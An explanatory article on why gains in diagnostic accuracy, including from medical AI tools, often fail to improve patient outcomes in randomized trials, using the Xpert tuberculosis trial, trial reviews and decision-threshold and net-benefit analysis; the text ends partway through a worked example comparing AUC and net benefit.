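# Why more accurate diagnosis often fails to improve patient outcomes in randomized trials

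## The steps from a test result to a patient's health

Diagnostic accuracy is how well a test's results match a patient's true condition. Researchers judge it against a reference standard, the best method they have for finding out what the patient has. A test can be a laboratory assay, a scan, a formula that estimates risk, or an AI system that reads X-rays or suggests diagnoses. A patient outcome is something that matters to the patient directly, such as death, complications, symptoms or quality of life. Better accuracy sometimes improves outcomes, but several things have to happen between a correct result and better health. Any of them can fail, or can happen just as well without the new test.

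Tuberculosis testing in southern Africa is a good example. The standard test in clinics there had long been smear microscopy, in which a technician looks for the bacteria in a patient's sputum under a microscope. Xpert MTB/RIF is a newer machine that detects the bacteria's DNA within two hours. Theron, Zijenah and colleagues (2013), in *Feasibility, accuracy, and clinical effect of point-of-care Xpert MTB/RIF testing*, randomly assigned 1,502 adults with symptoms, at five clinics in four countries, to one test or the other. The reference standard was culture, in which a laboratory grows the bacteria from sputum. Xpert detected 83% of culture-confirmed cases, and microscopy detected 50%. Six months later, the median illness score among treated patients with confirmed disease was the same in both groups, and 8% of the patients in each group had died.

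### Accuracy on a table of 1,000 patients

About 24% of the people in the trial had culture-confirmed tuberculosis. The table applies that figure, and the accuracy Theron and colleagues measured, to 1,000 patients per test.

| | Xpert | Smear microscopy |
|---|---|---|
| Have tuberculosis, test positive (true positives) | 199 | 120 |
| Have tuberculosis, test negative (false negatives) | 41 | 120 |
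| No tuberculosis, test positive (false positives) | 38 | 30 |
| No tuberculosis, test negative (true negatives) | 722 | 730 |
| Sensitivity | 83% | 50% |
| Specificity | 95% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 84% | 80% |
| Negative predictive value | 95% | 86% |

Prevalence is the share of tested people who have the condition, here 240 in 1,000. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition who test positive (199 of 240 for Xpert), and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative (722 of 760). A doctor needs to reason from the result to whether the patient has the condition. The positive predictive value is the share of people with a positive result who have the condition (199 of 237), and the negative predictive value is the share of people with a negative result who don't (722 of 763).

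Predictive values change with prevalence. If only 5% of patients had tuberculosis, Xpert would produce about 42 true positives and 48 false positives per 1,000 people, so its positive predictive value would fall from 84% to 47% with no change in the test. Sensitivity and specificity are only roughly stable. In the trial, Xpert's sensitivity was 93% in patients without HIV and 78% in patients with it, although *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats both measures as stable for practical purposes.

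Many tests, and most predictive models, produce a score, and the user picks the cut-off above which the result counts as positive. Lowering the cut-off raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance over all possible cut-offs. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen person with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For a yes-or-no test, if ties count as half, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 0.89 for Xpert and 0.73 for microscopy.

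### What a randomized trial adds

All of these numbers compare test results with a reference standard, and none depends on what anyone did next. To learn whether patients did better, researchers must compare people who got one test with people who got the other. In ordinary practice those groups also differ in other ways, since clinics that buy a new machine may have more staff, and doctors may order the new test for their sickest patients. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, including in ways nobody measured, so any later difference too large to be chance must come from the tests and the care that followed them. Rodger, Ramsay and Fergusson (2012), in *Diagnostic randomized controlled trials*, call randomized trials the gold standard for judging whether an intervention works, and note that researchers rarely run them for diagnostic tests.

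*Assessing the value of diagnostic tests* (Ferrante di Ruffano, Hyde and colleagues, 2012) uses the term "test-treatment trial" for a study that randomizes patients to different tests, follows their care, and measures outcomes only after treatment. The trial therefore evaluates the test and the care that follows it together. If patients do no better, the cause may be the test, the treatment, or how clinicians used the test result to choose the treatment.

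In Theron and colleagues' trial, 7.8% of the Xpert group and 8.3% of the microscopy group died, a risk difference of about 5 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients with Xpert. This is a small difference in a fairly small trial. *Effect of Xpert MTB/RIF on clinical outcomes in routine care settings* (Di Tanna, Khaki and colleagues, 2019) pooled the patient records from this trial and others of the same test. In the three trials that followed patients for six months, 4.5% died with Xpert and 5.3% with microscopy, or about 8 fewer deaths per 1,000 with Xpert.

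An odds ratio compares two groups' odds of an event, meaning the number of people who had it divided by the number who did not. The raw odds of death were 182 to 3,868 with Xpert and 217 to 3,876 with microscopy, a ratio of 0.84. After adjusting for age and gender and combining the trials one by one, Di Tanna and colleagues got 0.88. An odds ratio of 0.88 means roughly a 12% lower risk when the event is rare, but it exaggerates the change in risk when the event is common. A hazard ratio also uses the timing of events and compares the rates at which people in the two groups die over the follow-up period. There were 9.69 deaths per 100 person-years with Xpert and 11.63 with microscopy, for a hazard ratio of 0.83.

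Each of these estimates comes with a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. For the odds ratio, the interval ran from 0.68 to 1.14. That range includes both a 32% reduction in the odds of death and a ratio of 1, which means no difference, so the trials do not establish whether Xpert saves lives. Among patients with HIV, the hazard ratio was 0.76, with an interval of 0.60 to 0.97 that excludes 1. But that was a secondary analysis, and the odds ratio for six-month deaths in the same patients had an interval that just included 1. Di Tanna and colleagues call this modest evidence. A modest benefit from Xpert is therefore quite possible, but it is much smaller than the rise in sensitivity from 50% to 83% might have suggested.

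### Where the extra accuracy went

After a test, a clinician reads the result, weighs it alongside symptoms and other findings, makes a diagnosis and chooses a treatment. The patient must then receive the treatment, and it must work. Theron and colleagues recorded enough detail to show that Xpert's advantage shrinks at nearly every one of these steps.

On the first day, 81% of the culture-positive patients in the Xpert group had a positive result, compared with 43% in the microscopy group. By day 28 the figures were 98% and 97%, because the laboratories had sent culture results back to the clinics.

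Doctors in the microscopy group did not wait for culture, though. Patients had a chest X-ray on the day they came in, and the doctors knew that smears miss many cases, especially in people with HIV. A result changes a doctor's decision only if it moves the probability of disease across the point where treating becomes better than not treating, and many of these patients were probably past that point already. Smears missed 91 of the 182 culture-positive patients. Doctors treated 54 of the 91 anyway because of their X-rays and symptoms, and a few more once the culture came back. In the end, 85% of the culture-positive patients in the microscopy group were treated, against 92% in the Xpert group. The difference between the groups was therefore 33 percentage points in detection but only 7 points in treatment. Per 1,000 people tested, that is about 79 extra cases detected and about 17 extra treated.

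Doctors also treated many patients despite a negative result on the better test. In the Xpert group, they treated 127 of the 187 patients who had a negative result but an X-ray that looked like tuberculosis. Culture confirmed the disease in only 9 of the 130 people in the Xpert group who started treatment without any positive test.

Any gain in health therefore had to come from the 17 extra patients in 1,000, or from earlier treatment, and the median patient started treatment only one day earlier with Xpert. The illness scores could hardly have reflected any benefit to the 17, because the main analysis covered only culture-positive patients who had begun treatment, which left out untreated people in the microscopy group. The death counts included everyone, but 17 people in 1,000 would have to benefit enormously to change the whole group's death rate by an amount that a trial of this size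 could detect.

### Six levels of efficacy

Radiologists described a version of this chain decades ago. In 1972 the American College of Radiology set up a committee under Lee Lusted to study how imaging affects patients. The committee distinguished between whether imaging changed the probability of a diagnosis, whether it changed the planned therapy, and whether the patient ended up better off. *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging* (Fryback and Thornbury, 1991) built these effects into a six-level hierarchy, which became the best-known full statement of the chain.

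| Level | Question | Typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical | Does the test produce a usable result? | Image quality, reproducibility |
| 2. Diagnostic accuracy | Does the result match the patient's condition? | Sensitivity, specificity, AUC |
| 3. Diagnostic thinking | Does it change what the doctor believes? | Doctor's estimated probability of disease, before and after |
| 4. Therapeutic | Does it change the treatment plan? | Share of patients whose planned treatment changed |
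| 5. Patient outcome | Is the patient better off? | Deaths, symptoms, quality of life |
| 6. Societal | Is it worth the cost to society? | Costs set against health gained |

Fryback and Thornbury held that success at each lower level is necessary but not sufficient for success at the higher ones. The levels are still in use. According to *Beyond Accuracy*, a review of tests for infectious diseases, manufacturers' trials for US regulators mostly cover levels 1 and 2, while Medicare draws on the framework when deciding what to pay for. The review *Artificial intelligence in radiology* adapted the levels to sort the evidence for 100 commercial AI products.

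Levels 3 and 4 are hard to measure. In the early 1970s, a University of Michigan group asked doctors for their diagnosis, and how sure they were of it, before and after an X-ray of the urinary tract. The group had also hoped to measure the effect on treatment, but doctors balked at writing a plan for, say, a patient with blood in the urine who had not yet had the X-ray. Lijmer, Leeflang and Bossuyt (2009) describe this study in *Proposals for a Phased Evaluation of Medical Tests*. They add a more basic objection, that a doctor who changes a plan after a test may be changing it for the worse, and a doctor who ignores the test may be right. Studies at these levels mainly show how doctors behave, which is useful when a test has failed to help patients and researchers want to know whether the cause is something that training could fix. Lijmer and colleagues also reject the common reading of the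 levels as phases that a test must pass through in order, as a drug does. They argue that accuracy studies are neither sufficient nor always necessary for showing that a test benefits patients.

### Four routes from a test to health

A more accurate test is not always necessary to improve patients' health, because tests also affect health in ways unrelated to accuracy. Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues reviewed a large set of test-treatment trials and grouped the mechanisms into four routes.

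The most familiar way a test result affects a patient's health is by changing treatment decisions. For example, examining the bladder under fluorescent light finds more early cancers than using white light. In one trial, surgeons using fluorescent light removed more of these cancers at the first diagnosis, and the cancer came back less often.

The testing procedure itself can also affect a patient's health. To find out whether breast cancer has spread, surgeons can remove a few sentinel lymph nodes or clear the nodes from the armpit. The smaller operation causes much less arm swelling and numbness, whatever the pathologist finds.

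Timing can also matter on its own. Ferrante di Ruffano and Deeks (2015), in *Test-treatment RCTs are sheep in wolves' clothing*, discuss a trial of bedside ultrasound for injured patients in the emergency department. Patients who had the scan reached surgery in 57 minutes on average, compared with 166 minutes for those who didn't, and had fewer serious complications. Ferrante di Ruffano and Deeks attribute the benefit mainly to speed.

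Finally, a test can affect health through what patients and clinicians believe. People with lower back pain who had an X-ray later reported more pain and worse health than those who only saw a doctor, perhaps because harmless abnormalities on the image gave them a reason to think of themselves as ill. Clinicians' beliefs also affect care, for instance when a doctor who fears a lawsuit orders further tests.

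A single test can affect a patient's health through several routes at once, sometimes in opposite directions. Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues consider replacing the usual series of images with PET-CT, a combined scan, when doctors suspect that breast cancer has returned. PET-CT should be more accurate, and one scan could be quicker than several. But waiting for a specialist to interpret it could cancel the time saved, and doctors might at first hesitate to base treatment on one scan. In the tuberculosis trial, both tests needed only a sputum sample, so the procedure could not have made much difference and any benefit had to come through another route.

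### Patient, surrogate and process outcomes

Trials of tests report many kinds of result besides patient outcomes. A process outcome is a measure of the care given, such as the time until treatment starts or whether the notes contain an appropriate diagnosis. A surrogate outcome is a measure used in place of a patient outcome because researchers expect it to predict one. For example, researchers may count the polyps doctors find during colonoscopies instead of later cancers, because removing polyps should prevent cancer.

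A measure such as time to treatment is a process outcome when it helps explain how a test worked, and a surrogate when someone offers it as evidence that patients benefited. Di Tanna and colleagues list accuracy itself among the surrogates that may improve without improving patients' health, and Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues caution against using it as a surrogate.

Process outcomes need careful interpretation even when researchers use them only to explain a result. Ferrante di Ruffano and Deeks point out that a better test can improve decisions by changing which people get treatment, without changing how many do. This happened to some extent in the tuberculosis trial. By day 56, nearly the same share of patients were on treatment in the Xpert group (43%) and the microscopy group (42%), but 170 of the treated patients in the Xpert group had culture-confirmed disease, compared with 154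 in the slightly larger microscopy group.

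## What counts of randomized trials show

The tuberculosis trial may not be typical. Two research groups have collected randomized trials of tests from across medicine and counted how many improved an outcome that matters to patients. Both found that most did not. Reviews of medical AI trials report success rates of 71% to 81%, but they mostly count successes on measures other than patients' health, so the two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to.

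### Ordinary diagnostic tests

Siontis and colleagues (2014), in *Diagnostic tests often fail to lead to changes in patient outcomes*, gathered 140 trials that reported at least one patient outcome. The trials contained 153 comparisons between testing strategies, and patient outcomes improved significantly in 28 of them (18%). If the strategies were all equally good, about 5% of comparisons would still show a significant difference by chance at the usual threshold, and half of those would favor the new test. That would be about 4 of the 153 comparisons, so at least some of the tests probably did help patients.

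In *Systematic survey of randomized trials evaluating the impact of alternative diagnostic strategies* (2017), El Dib, Tikkinen and colleagues searched MEDLINE, a large database of medical journals, for trials published up to 2013. They read a random sample of the records and found 103 eligible trials, leaving out trials of screening in people without symptoms. Only 12 of the 103 (11.6%) had a significant result on any outcome important to patients.

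They also worked out which of the non-significant trials had adequate statistical power, defined as an 80% chance of detecting a 25% reduction in risk if the new test produced one.

| Outcome | Trials reporting it | Significant result | Adequate power among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 41 | 1 | 2 of 40 |
| Complications and other illness | 63 | 11 | 10 of 52 |
| Symptoms, quality of life, function | 14 | 1 | 3 of 13 |
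| Composite of several outcomes | 10 | 1 | 0 of 9 |

Only one of the 41 trials that measured deaths found a significant reduction. It compared PET scans with conventional methods for finding out how far suspected lung cancer had spread. One such result in 41 is about what chance would produce if no test had any effect on deaths. But the median trial in the whole survey had only 248 patients, and only 2 of the other 40 mortality trials could reliably have detected a 25% reduction in deaths. So these results can't distinguish tests that save no lives from tests that save a modest number.

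Some of the positive results are also weaker than they look. Among the 11 trials in the row for complications and other illness, a few measured clear harms, such as bleeding after treatment for an irregular heartbeat. Others measured the care patients received, such as whether emergency departments successfully discharged people with chest pain. The improvement in one trial was fewer headaches and flushes from one drug used during a heart scan than from another, which benefits patients but has nothing to do with a better diagnosis.

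Most of the trials also let clinicians decide how to respond to the test. Only 17 of the 103 had a strict protocol in both groups that linked each test result to a particular course of action. In the others, it is especially hard to tell which step between the test and the patient's health caused a null result.

### Whether accuracy should predict outcomes

Siontis and colleagues also checked whether more accurate tests produced larger benefits. They measured accuracy with the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in people with the condition divided by the odds in people without it. In the tuberculosis example, this ratio is about 92 for Xpert and 24 for smear microscopy. The correlation between the new test's diagnostic odds ratio and the size of its effect on patients was weak and not statistically significant (-0.24, P = 0.51).

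This correlation provides almost no evidence about whether accuracy matters. Taken literally, it means that more accurate tests helped patients slightly less. But by the standard formula, a correlation of -0.24 with a P value of 0.51 implies only about ten data points. With so few, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly -0.76 to 0.46, which is consistent with a strong negative relationship, no relationship, or a fairly substantial positive one.

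More data were available on treatment. The correlation between a test's effect on patient outcomes and its effect on how often patients received further treatment was 0.18 (P = 0.08). By the same reasoning, this implies roughly 95 comparisons and a 95% confidence interval from about -0.02 to 0.37, so a strong relationship is unlikely.

Even with many more trials, the correlation with accuracy would be hard to interpret. The diagnostic odds ratio describes the new test alone, whereas any benefit from accuracy depends on the improvement over the old test. An excellent test that replaces a nearly excellent one should change very little. The trials also covered many conditions, and treatment helps much more in some than in others. Accuracy could matter a great deal within each condition and still show no correlation across all of them.

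Ferrante di Ruffano and Deeks objected that Siontis and colleagues had treated accuracy as the only way a test can improve health, although speed, the procedure itself and people's beliefs also matter. Faster surgery probably explains why injured patients had fewer complications in the bedside ultrasound trial, which Siontis and colleagues had used as an example. Patients who had the ultrasound also had fewer CT scans, but Ferrante di Ruffano and Deeks consider this unrelated to their better health.

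The number of further tests or treatments is a poor measure of decision quality. It can rise because a more accurate test finds more disease, or because a less accurate test leaves doctors unsure. Whether an increase is good or bad depends on the clinical situation, so there is no reason to expect the same relationship between this number and decision quality everywhere.

These objections seem right, so the missing correlation is weak evidence against accuracy. But the objections don't show that accuracy predicts benefit well. If tests often help by being faster or less invasive, accuracy alone leaves out much of what determines whether a test will help. Ferrante di Ruffano and Deeks agree that accuracy isn't enough, but they disagree with Siontis and colleagues' call for more randomized trials. They would often prefer models that link separate pieces of evidence, because trials of tests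 have to be very large when most patients would get the same treatment either way.

### Trials of medical AI

The AI reviews instead mostly count how many trials succeeded on their primary endpoint. Researchers choose this outcome as the trial's main measure of success, and it need not be a patient outcome.

Han, Acosta and colleagues (2024), in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, reviewed 86 trials published between 2018 and late 2023. They counted 70 (81%) as favorable. The primary endpoint improved significantly in 65 of these, and the other 5 showed that the AI was non-inferior, meaning not worse than the alternative by more than a set margin.

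The primary endpoint was diagnostic yield or performance in 46 of the 86 trials, such as how many polyps doctors found. In 18 it was a measure of how well care was managed, and in 7 it was a clinical decision. Only 15 trials had a primary endpoint in the category of patient behavior and symptoms, which includes whether patients followed through on a referral for eye care. Many of the trials were also similar, with 37 testing AI that analyzes video in gastroenterology and four groups running 24 of those.

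Later reviews give similar success rates. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues, 2026) covered 54 trials and counted 40 (74%) as positive, although its trial-by-trial list has 39 positive trials. Only two trials had deaths as the primary endpoint. About a dozen more measured symptoms, well-being or daily function, for example with pain scores or depression questionnaires.

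Nearly all of that dozen tested chatbots, exercise programs and other tools that treat or coach patients directly. These are closer to treatments than to tests. Only three of the 54 trials gave clinicians a prediction or recommendation and used a patient outcome as a primary endpoint:

- A decision support tool for pneumonia in emergency departments reduced deaths within 30 days (adjusted odds ratio 0.62), but Ceccarelli and colleagues rate the trial at high risk of bias.
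- An alert based on electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) reduced deaths within 90 days from 4.3% to 3.6%.
- A tool for managing childhood asthma cut the time doctors spent reviewing records from 11.3 to 3.5 minutes. Asthma attacks occurred in 12% of children with the tool and 15% without it, which was not a significant difference.

Trials of chatbots and similar tools succeeded most consistently, with 19 of 22 positive. Only 2 of the 22 had a low risk of bias. Many compared the tool with a waiting list, and the patients knew whether they had received it and rated their own symptoms. That design tends to favor the tool.

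Cardiology has some of the largest AI trials. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (Ong, Ang and colleagues, 2026) found 31 trials, of which 22 (71%) reported a significant benefit on the primary endpoint. Only three had what the reviewers call a hard clinical endpoint (deaths, new vascular events such as strokes, and the return of an irregular heartbeat). All three were positive, although the heartbeat trial used AI to guide a procedure, which makes it closer to a trial of a treatment than of diagnosis. Six trials had the length of a procedure or examination as their primary endpoint, and all six were positive.

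These counts depend heavily on what the reviewers accept as a clinical benefit. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* (Hadida Barzilai, Sudri and colleagues, 2025) reported that 5 of 11 cardiology trials improved clinical events, a much larger share than Ong and colleagues' 3 of 31. Most of the 11 trials are in both reviews, but Hadida Barzilai and colleagues included treatment adherence and early diagnosis among their patient-important outcomes, and a diagnosis helps the patient only if something useful follows from it. None of the 11 trials collected patients' own reports of their health.

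A July 2026 scoping review by Yan and colleagues, summarized by OC Academy, found that existing radiology trials have a high risk of bias and rely heavily on surrogate endpoints. *Meta-Analysis Examines Impact of AI in Radiology for Cancer Detection* (Hall, 2025) describes a pooled analysis of 49 cancer detection trials, 39 of them on colorectal cancer. AI increased the detection of adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, by 22%, but had no significant effect on the detection of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous.

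### How both counts can be right

| Review | Trials | Counted as successful | Outcome counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siontis and colleagues | 140 (153 comparisons) | 18% | Patient outcomes |
| El Dib and colleagues | 103 | 12% | Patient outcomes, loosely defined |
| Han and colleagues | 86 | 81% | Primary endpoint; 15 on patient behavior or symptoms |
| Ceccarelli and colleagues | 54 | 74% | Primary endpoint; 2 on deaths, about 12 on symptoms or function |
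| Ong and colleagues | 31 | 71% | Primary endpoint; 3 on hard clinical events |

The same trial can count as a success in one kind of review and a failure in the other. Suppose the primary endpoint in Theron and colleagues' tuberculosis trial had been the share of cases detected on the first day. The AI reviewers would have counted the trial as positive because Xpert detected far more, while the earlier surveys would have counted it as negative because patients did no better.

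Ceccarelli and colleagues' review includes a trial of an AI system that looked for diagnoses missing from patients' records. The system led clinicians to add 4.6 times as many diagnoses as usual, though they accepted only 22% of its alerts. Later measures of care quality did not improve significantly, but the review counts the trial as positive because its primary endpoint was how complete the records were.

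Trials also reach significance more easily on endpoints that the tool affects directly. Software that highlights possible polyps acts directly on the number of polyps found, and every colonoscopy in the trial provides information about that number. Deaths are rarer, and most have nothing to do with the tool. Researchers also usually make a trial large enough to detect a change in its primary endpoint. El Dib and colleagues instead chose the most important patient outcome in each category themselves, and many trials were probably not designed to detect a change in it.

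The AI success rate is therefore not evidence that AI helps patients more often than ordinary tests do, or that it fails to help them. Between them, Ceccarelli and colleagues and Ong and colleagues list four trials with deaths or major clinical events as the primary endpoint, and all four were positive. That is a better record than 1 in 41, but four is a small number, and researchers may be less likely to publish or highlight trials that fail. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, draws a similar distinction between changes in what clinicians do, which are clear, and changes in what happens to patients, for which there is much less evidence.

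### Problems with counting significant results

All of these percentages come from vote counting, in which reviewers sort trials into successes and failures and count each group. This method doesn't account for the size of each trial or of its effect. In Ceccarelli and colleagues' count, a trial with 20 doctors interviewing simulated patients has the same weight as one that covered 288,832 alerts. The sorting can also be arbitrary. Ceccarelli and colleagues classify an AI pain therapy program as positive because it was non-inferior to therapy by telephone, but classify an AI diabetes prevention program as neutral even though it was non-inferior to a human coach.

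A meta-analysis avoids some of this by pooling effect sizes, with more weight on more precise trials. Ong and colleagues did this for three trials of phone apps for people with high blood pressure. In one, with 297 patients, the estimated reduction in systolic pressure was 2.0 mm Hg, with an interval from a 4.9 reduction to a 0.8 increase. A vote count would record this trial as a failure. The pooled estimate was a 3.2 mm Hg reduction, with an interval of 0.9 to 5.5, so the 297-patient trial may well have missed a real effect.

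A pooled result is only as good as the trials behind it. Ong and colleagues also pooled three trials of AI that reads medical images and supports treatment decisions. Major cardiovascular events occurred in 3.2% of patients with the AI and 4.3% without it (risk ratio 0.74, 0.58 to 0.96). That would be a substantial benefit, with 11 fewer events per 1,000 patients. But one trial of stroke patients in China supplied more than 90% of the patients, and removing any one of the three trials made the result statistically nonsignificant. The reviewers rate the certainty of this evidence as low.

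Publication bias, the tendency for favorable results to reach print more often, could also inflate all of these figures. If half of all completed AI trials succeeded, and researchers published every success but only a third of the failures, 75% of published trials would be positive, which is close to what the reviews found. Nobody knows the real proportions. Han and colleagues cite an analysis of 627 registered trials of AI technologies, of which only 9 could readily be identified as published. Many of the rest were probably still running, but there could be enough unpublished results among them to cause substantial bias.

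Trials of patient outcomes are also rare. Of 1,357 AI devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, researchers had tested only 3 for effects on outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions, the radiology news site AuntMinnie reported in *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*.

Low power biases the counts in the opposite direction, by making useful tests look useless. Siontis and colleagues' 18% success rate illustrates the size of this effect, assuming that 2.5% of useless tests come out significantly better by chance and that there is no publication bias. If each trial had an 80% chance of detecting a real benefit, an 18% success rate would mean that about 20% of the tests help patients. If each trial had only a 30% chance, it would mean that about 57% do. El Dib and colleagues' power figures suggest that 30% is closer to the truth for most trials,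 and for deaths it may be too high.

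## When a more accurate result changes the best decision

Small trials can miss real benefits, but there is also a theoretical argument that a better test should never make patients worse off. It has three premises:

- A decision-maker who always picks the option with the highest expected benefit never expects to do worse by looking at free information first.
- This decision-maker also expects to do at least as well with a more informative test as with a less informative one, whatever the decision is about.
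- A more accurate test is more informative.

If these claims are true, a clinic that switches to a more accurate test can expect to help its patients or, at worst, leave them as they were. Mathematicians have proved the claims about free information and informative tests, but only for an idealized decision-maker. Whether a more accurate test is also more informative depends on how researchers measure accuracy, and a test with a higher AUC is not always more informative.

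### Why free information should not hurt

Suppose a group of patients all look the same to a doctor. Without a test, the doctor has to choose one action for all of them. With a test, the doctor can choose different actions for those who test positive and those who test negative, or the same action for both. The best plan with the test is therefore at least as good, on average, as the best plan without it, and it is better only if some result would change what the doctor does. This follows from a short proof about free information that I. J. Good published in 1967. *The Value of Knowledge*, by Skyrms, explains the proof and traces the idea to two unpublished pages by Frank Ramsey from the 1920s.

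The theorem is about averages, so a free test can still mislead a doctor about a particular patient. It also depends on several idealizations.

Good's theorem requires the doctor to have definite probabilities and to know how much good and harm each action does. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that the theorem doesn't extend to people whose probabilities are imprecise, such as a doctor who would only say that a patient's risk is somewhere between 5% and 20%.

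The test must be free, and Ahmed and Salow point out in *Don't Look Now* that this rules out spending money or time, or losing other opportunities. The test also must not change the thing it measures. Skyrms gives the example of an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello makes sure a match is dry by lighting it. Medical tests often break this rule in a small way, as when a biopsy causes an infection.

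Finally, the doctor must use the result correctly and expect to do so. Skyrms imagines a compulsive loser who interprets every result correctly but then picks the worst option, so that even free information is harmful.

Good's theorem compares a test with no test, while David Blackwell's work from the early 1950s compares two tests. In Blackwell's sense, one test is more informative than another if you could reproduce the second test's results by adding random noise to the first's. *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures* (2024) summarizes the main result, that a test is more informative in this sense if and only if its expected payoff is at least as high in every decision problem.

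For a condition that a patient either has or doesn't have, ROC curves show whether one test is more informative than another. A ROC curve plots a test's sensitivity at each cut-off against its false positive rate, the share of people without the condition whom it flags. Straight lines join the points, because a doctor could choose at random between two cut-offs. A theorem in Goela and Raginsky (2018), *Channel Polarization through the Lens of Blackwell Measures*, implies that one test is at least as informative as another, and so at least as useful for every decision, exactly when its curve is nowhere below the other's. If the curves cross, neither test is better for every decision.

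Xpert passes this check against smear microscopy, even though its specificity in the tuberculosis trial was slightly lower. A doctor who ignored a random fifth of the positive Xpert results would match microscopy's specificity and still detect 66% of cases, compared with 50% for microscopy. So an ideal doctor could expect to do at least as well with Xpert, whatever the treatment. But the gain could be zero, and we can't work out its size from the theorems.

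### The decision threshold

The size of the gain depends on when treatment is worthwhile. Let p be the probability that a patient has a disease. Let B be the benefit of treating a patient who has it, and H the harm of treating a patient who doesn't, both on the same scale. On average, treatment gains p × B and costs (1 − p) × H. These are equal when p reaches the decision threshold:

p* = H / (H + B)

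Above p*, treating is better than not treating. This formula comes from the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer.

Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, give the example of a drug that lowers the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and causes a serious side effect in 1% of the people who take it. If the side effect is as bad as a heart attack, B is 0.09, because someone who would otherwise have a heart attack has a 10% chance of avoiding it and a 1% chance of getting the side effect. Anyone else has only the 1% chance of the side effect, so H is 0.01. The threshold is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.09), or 10%. If the drug lowered the risk by a fifth instead, B would be 0.19 and the threshold would fall to 5%. The threshold therefore depends on how well the treatment works, which is separate from the patient's risk.

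A test result matters only if it moves a patient from one side of the threshold to the other. Suppose, for illustration, that treatment is worthwhile when the probability of tuberculosis is above 20%. The table shows this probability after each result, for patients who start at different probabilities. It is based on the trial's accuracy figures and the assumption that they are the same for all patients.

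| Before the test | Negative smear | Negative Xpert | Positive smear | Positive Xpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 11% | 14% |
| 24% | 14% | 5% | 80% | 84% |
| 45% | 30% | 13% | 91% | 93% |
| 80% | 68% | 42% | 98% | 99% |

Neither Xpert nor a smear should change the treatment decision for a patient whose chance of tuberculosis before testing is 1% or 80%. At 24%, both tests can change the decision, and Xpert is better because it misses fewer cases. At 45%, only Xpert can change it, because a patient with a negative smear still has a 30% chance of tuberculosis and should be treated anyway.

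With this threshold, Xpert can change the decision for patients whose initial probability of disease is between about 1.5% and 58%, and microscopy for those between about 2% and 32%. These ranges assume that the tests have no cost or risk. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived the limits for tests that carry risks, calling the lower one the "testing" threshold and the upper one the "test-treatment" threshold. A riskier test has a narrower range between them.

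The doctors in the trial don't seem to have used a threshold anywhere near 20%, since only 7% of the people they treated without a positive test in the Xpert group had culture-confirmed disease. Culture misses some cases, but the doctors probably either had a much lower threshold or trusted the X-rays too much.

### Net benefit

Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, turned the threshold into a way to score tests and prediction models. Compared with treating nobody, a model gains B for each true positive (TP) and loses H for each false positive (FP). Dividing the total by B and by the number of patients, N, gives the net benefit. At the threshold, H/B equals p*/(1 − p*), so only the threshold has to be known:

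Net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × p*/(1 − p*)

Net benefit is measured in true positives per person tested, so a net benefit of 0.05 is as good as finding 5 cases in every 100 people with no false positives. At a threshold of 10%, p*/(1 − p*) is 1/9, so failing to treat someone who needs treatment is nine times as bad as treating someone who doesn't.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients will have a heart attack, and that doctors treat everyone whose predicted risk is at least 10%.

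| | Model A | Model B | Treat everyone | Treat no one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 80 | 75 | 100 | 0 |
| False positives | 300 | 200 | 900 | 0 |
| Net benefit | 0.047 | 0.053 | 0 | 0 |

For every 1,000 patients, Model A identifies 5 more future heart attacks than Model B, but it also leads doctors to treat 100 more people who don't need treatment. Those 100 false positives count for as much as 11 true positives, so Model B has the higher net benefit, by the equivalent of about 6 true positives.

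Net benefit can also be expressed as the number of unnecessary treatments avoided. Compared with treating everyone, Model B spares 700 of every 1,000 patients unnecessary treatment but misses 25 heart attacks, which are weighted as equal to 225 unnecessary treatments. The net gain is equivalent to avoiding 475 unnecessary treatments per 1,000 patients without missing any heart attacks. Vickers and colleagues recommend this version when the usual practice is to treat everyone.

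Accuracy, meaning the share of patients classified correctly, would be a poor guide here. It is 68% for Model A, 77.5% for Model B, and 90% for treating no one. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that this measure counts both kinds of error as equally bad, which amounts to a threshold of 50%.

### A higher AUC with a lower net benefit

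Model A can have the higher AUC even though Model B leads to better decisions. Suppose each model sorts patients into four groups and the predicted risks are correct.

| Group | A: risk | A: heart attacks | A: others | B: risk | B: heart attacks | B: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 53% | 50 | 45 | 36% | 25 | 45 |
| Second | 11% | 30 | 255 | 24% | 50 | 155 |
| Third | 7% | 15 | 200 | 4% | 13 | 300 |
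| Lowest | 1% | 5 | 400 | 3% | 12 | 400 |

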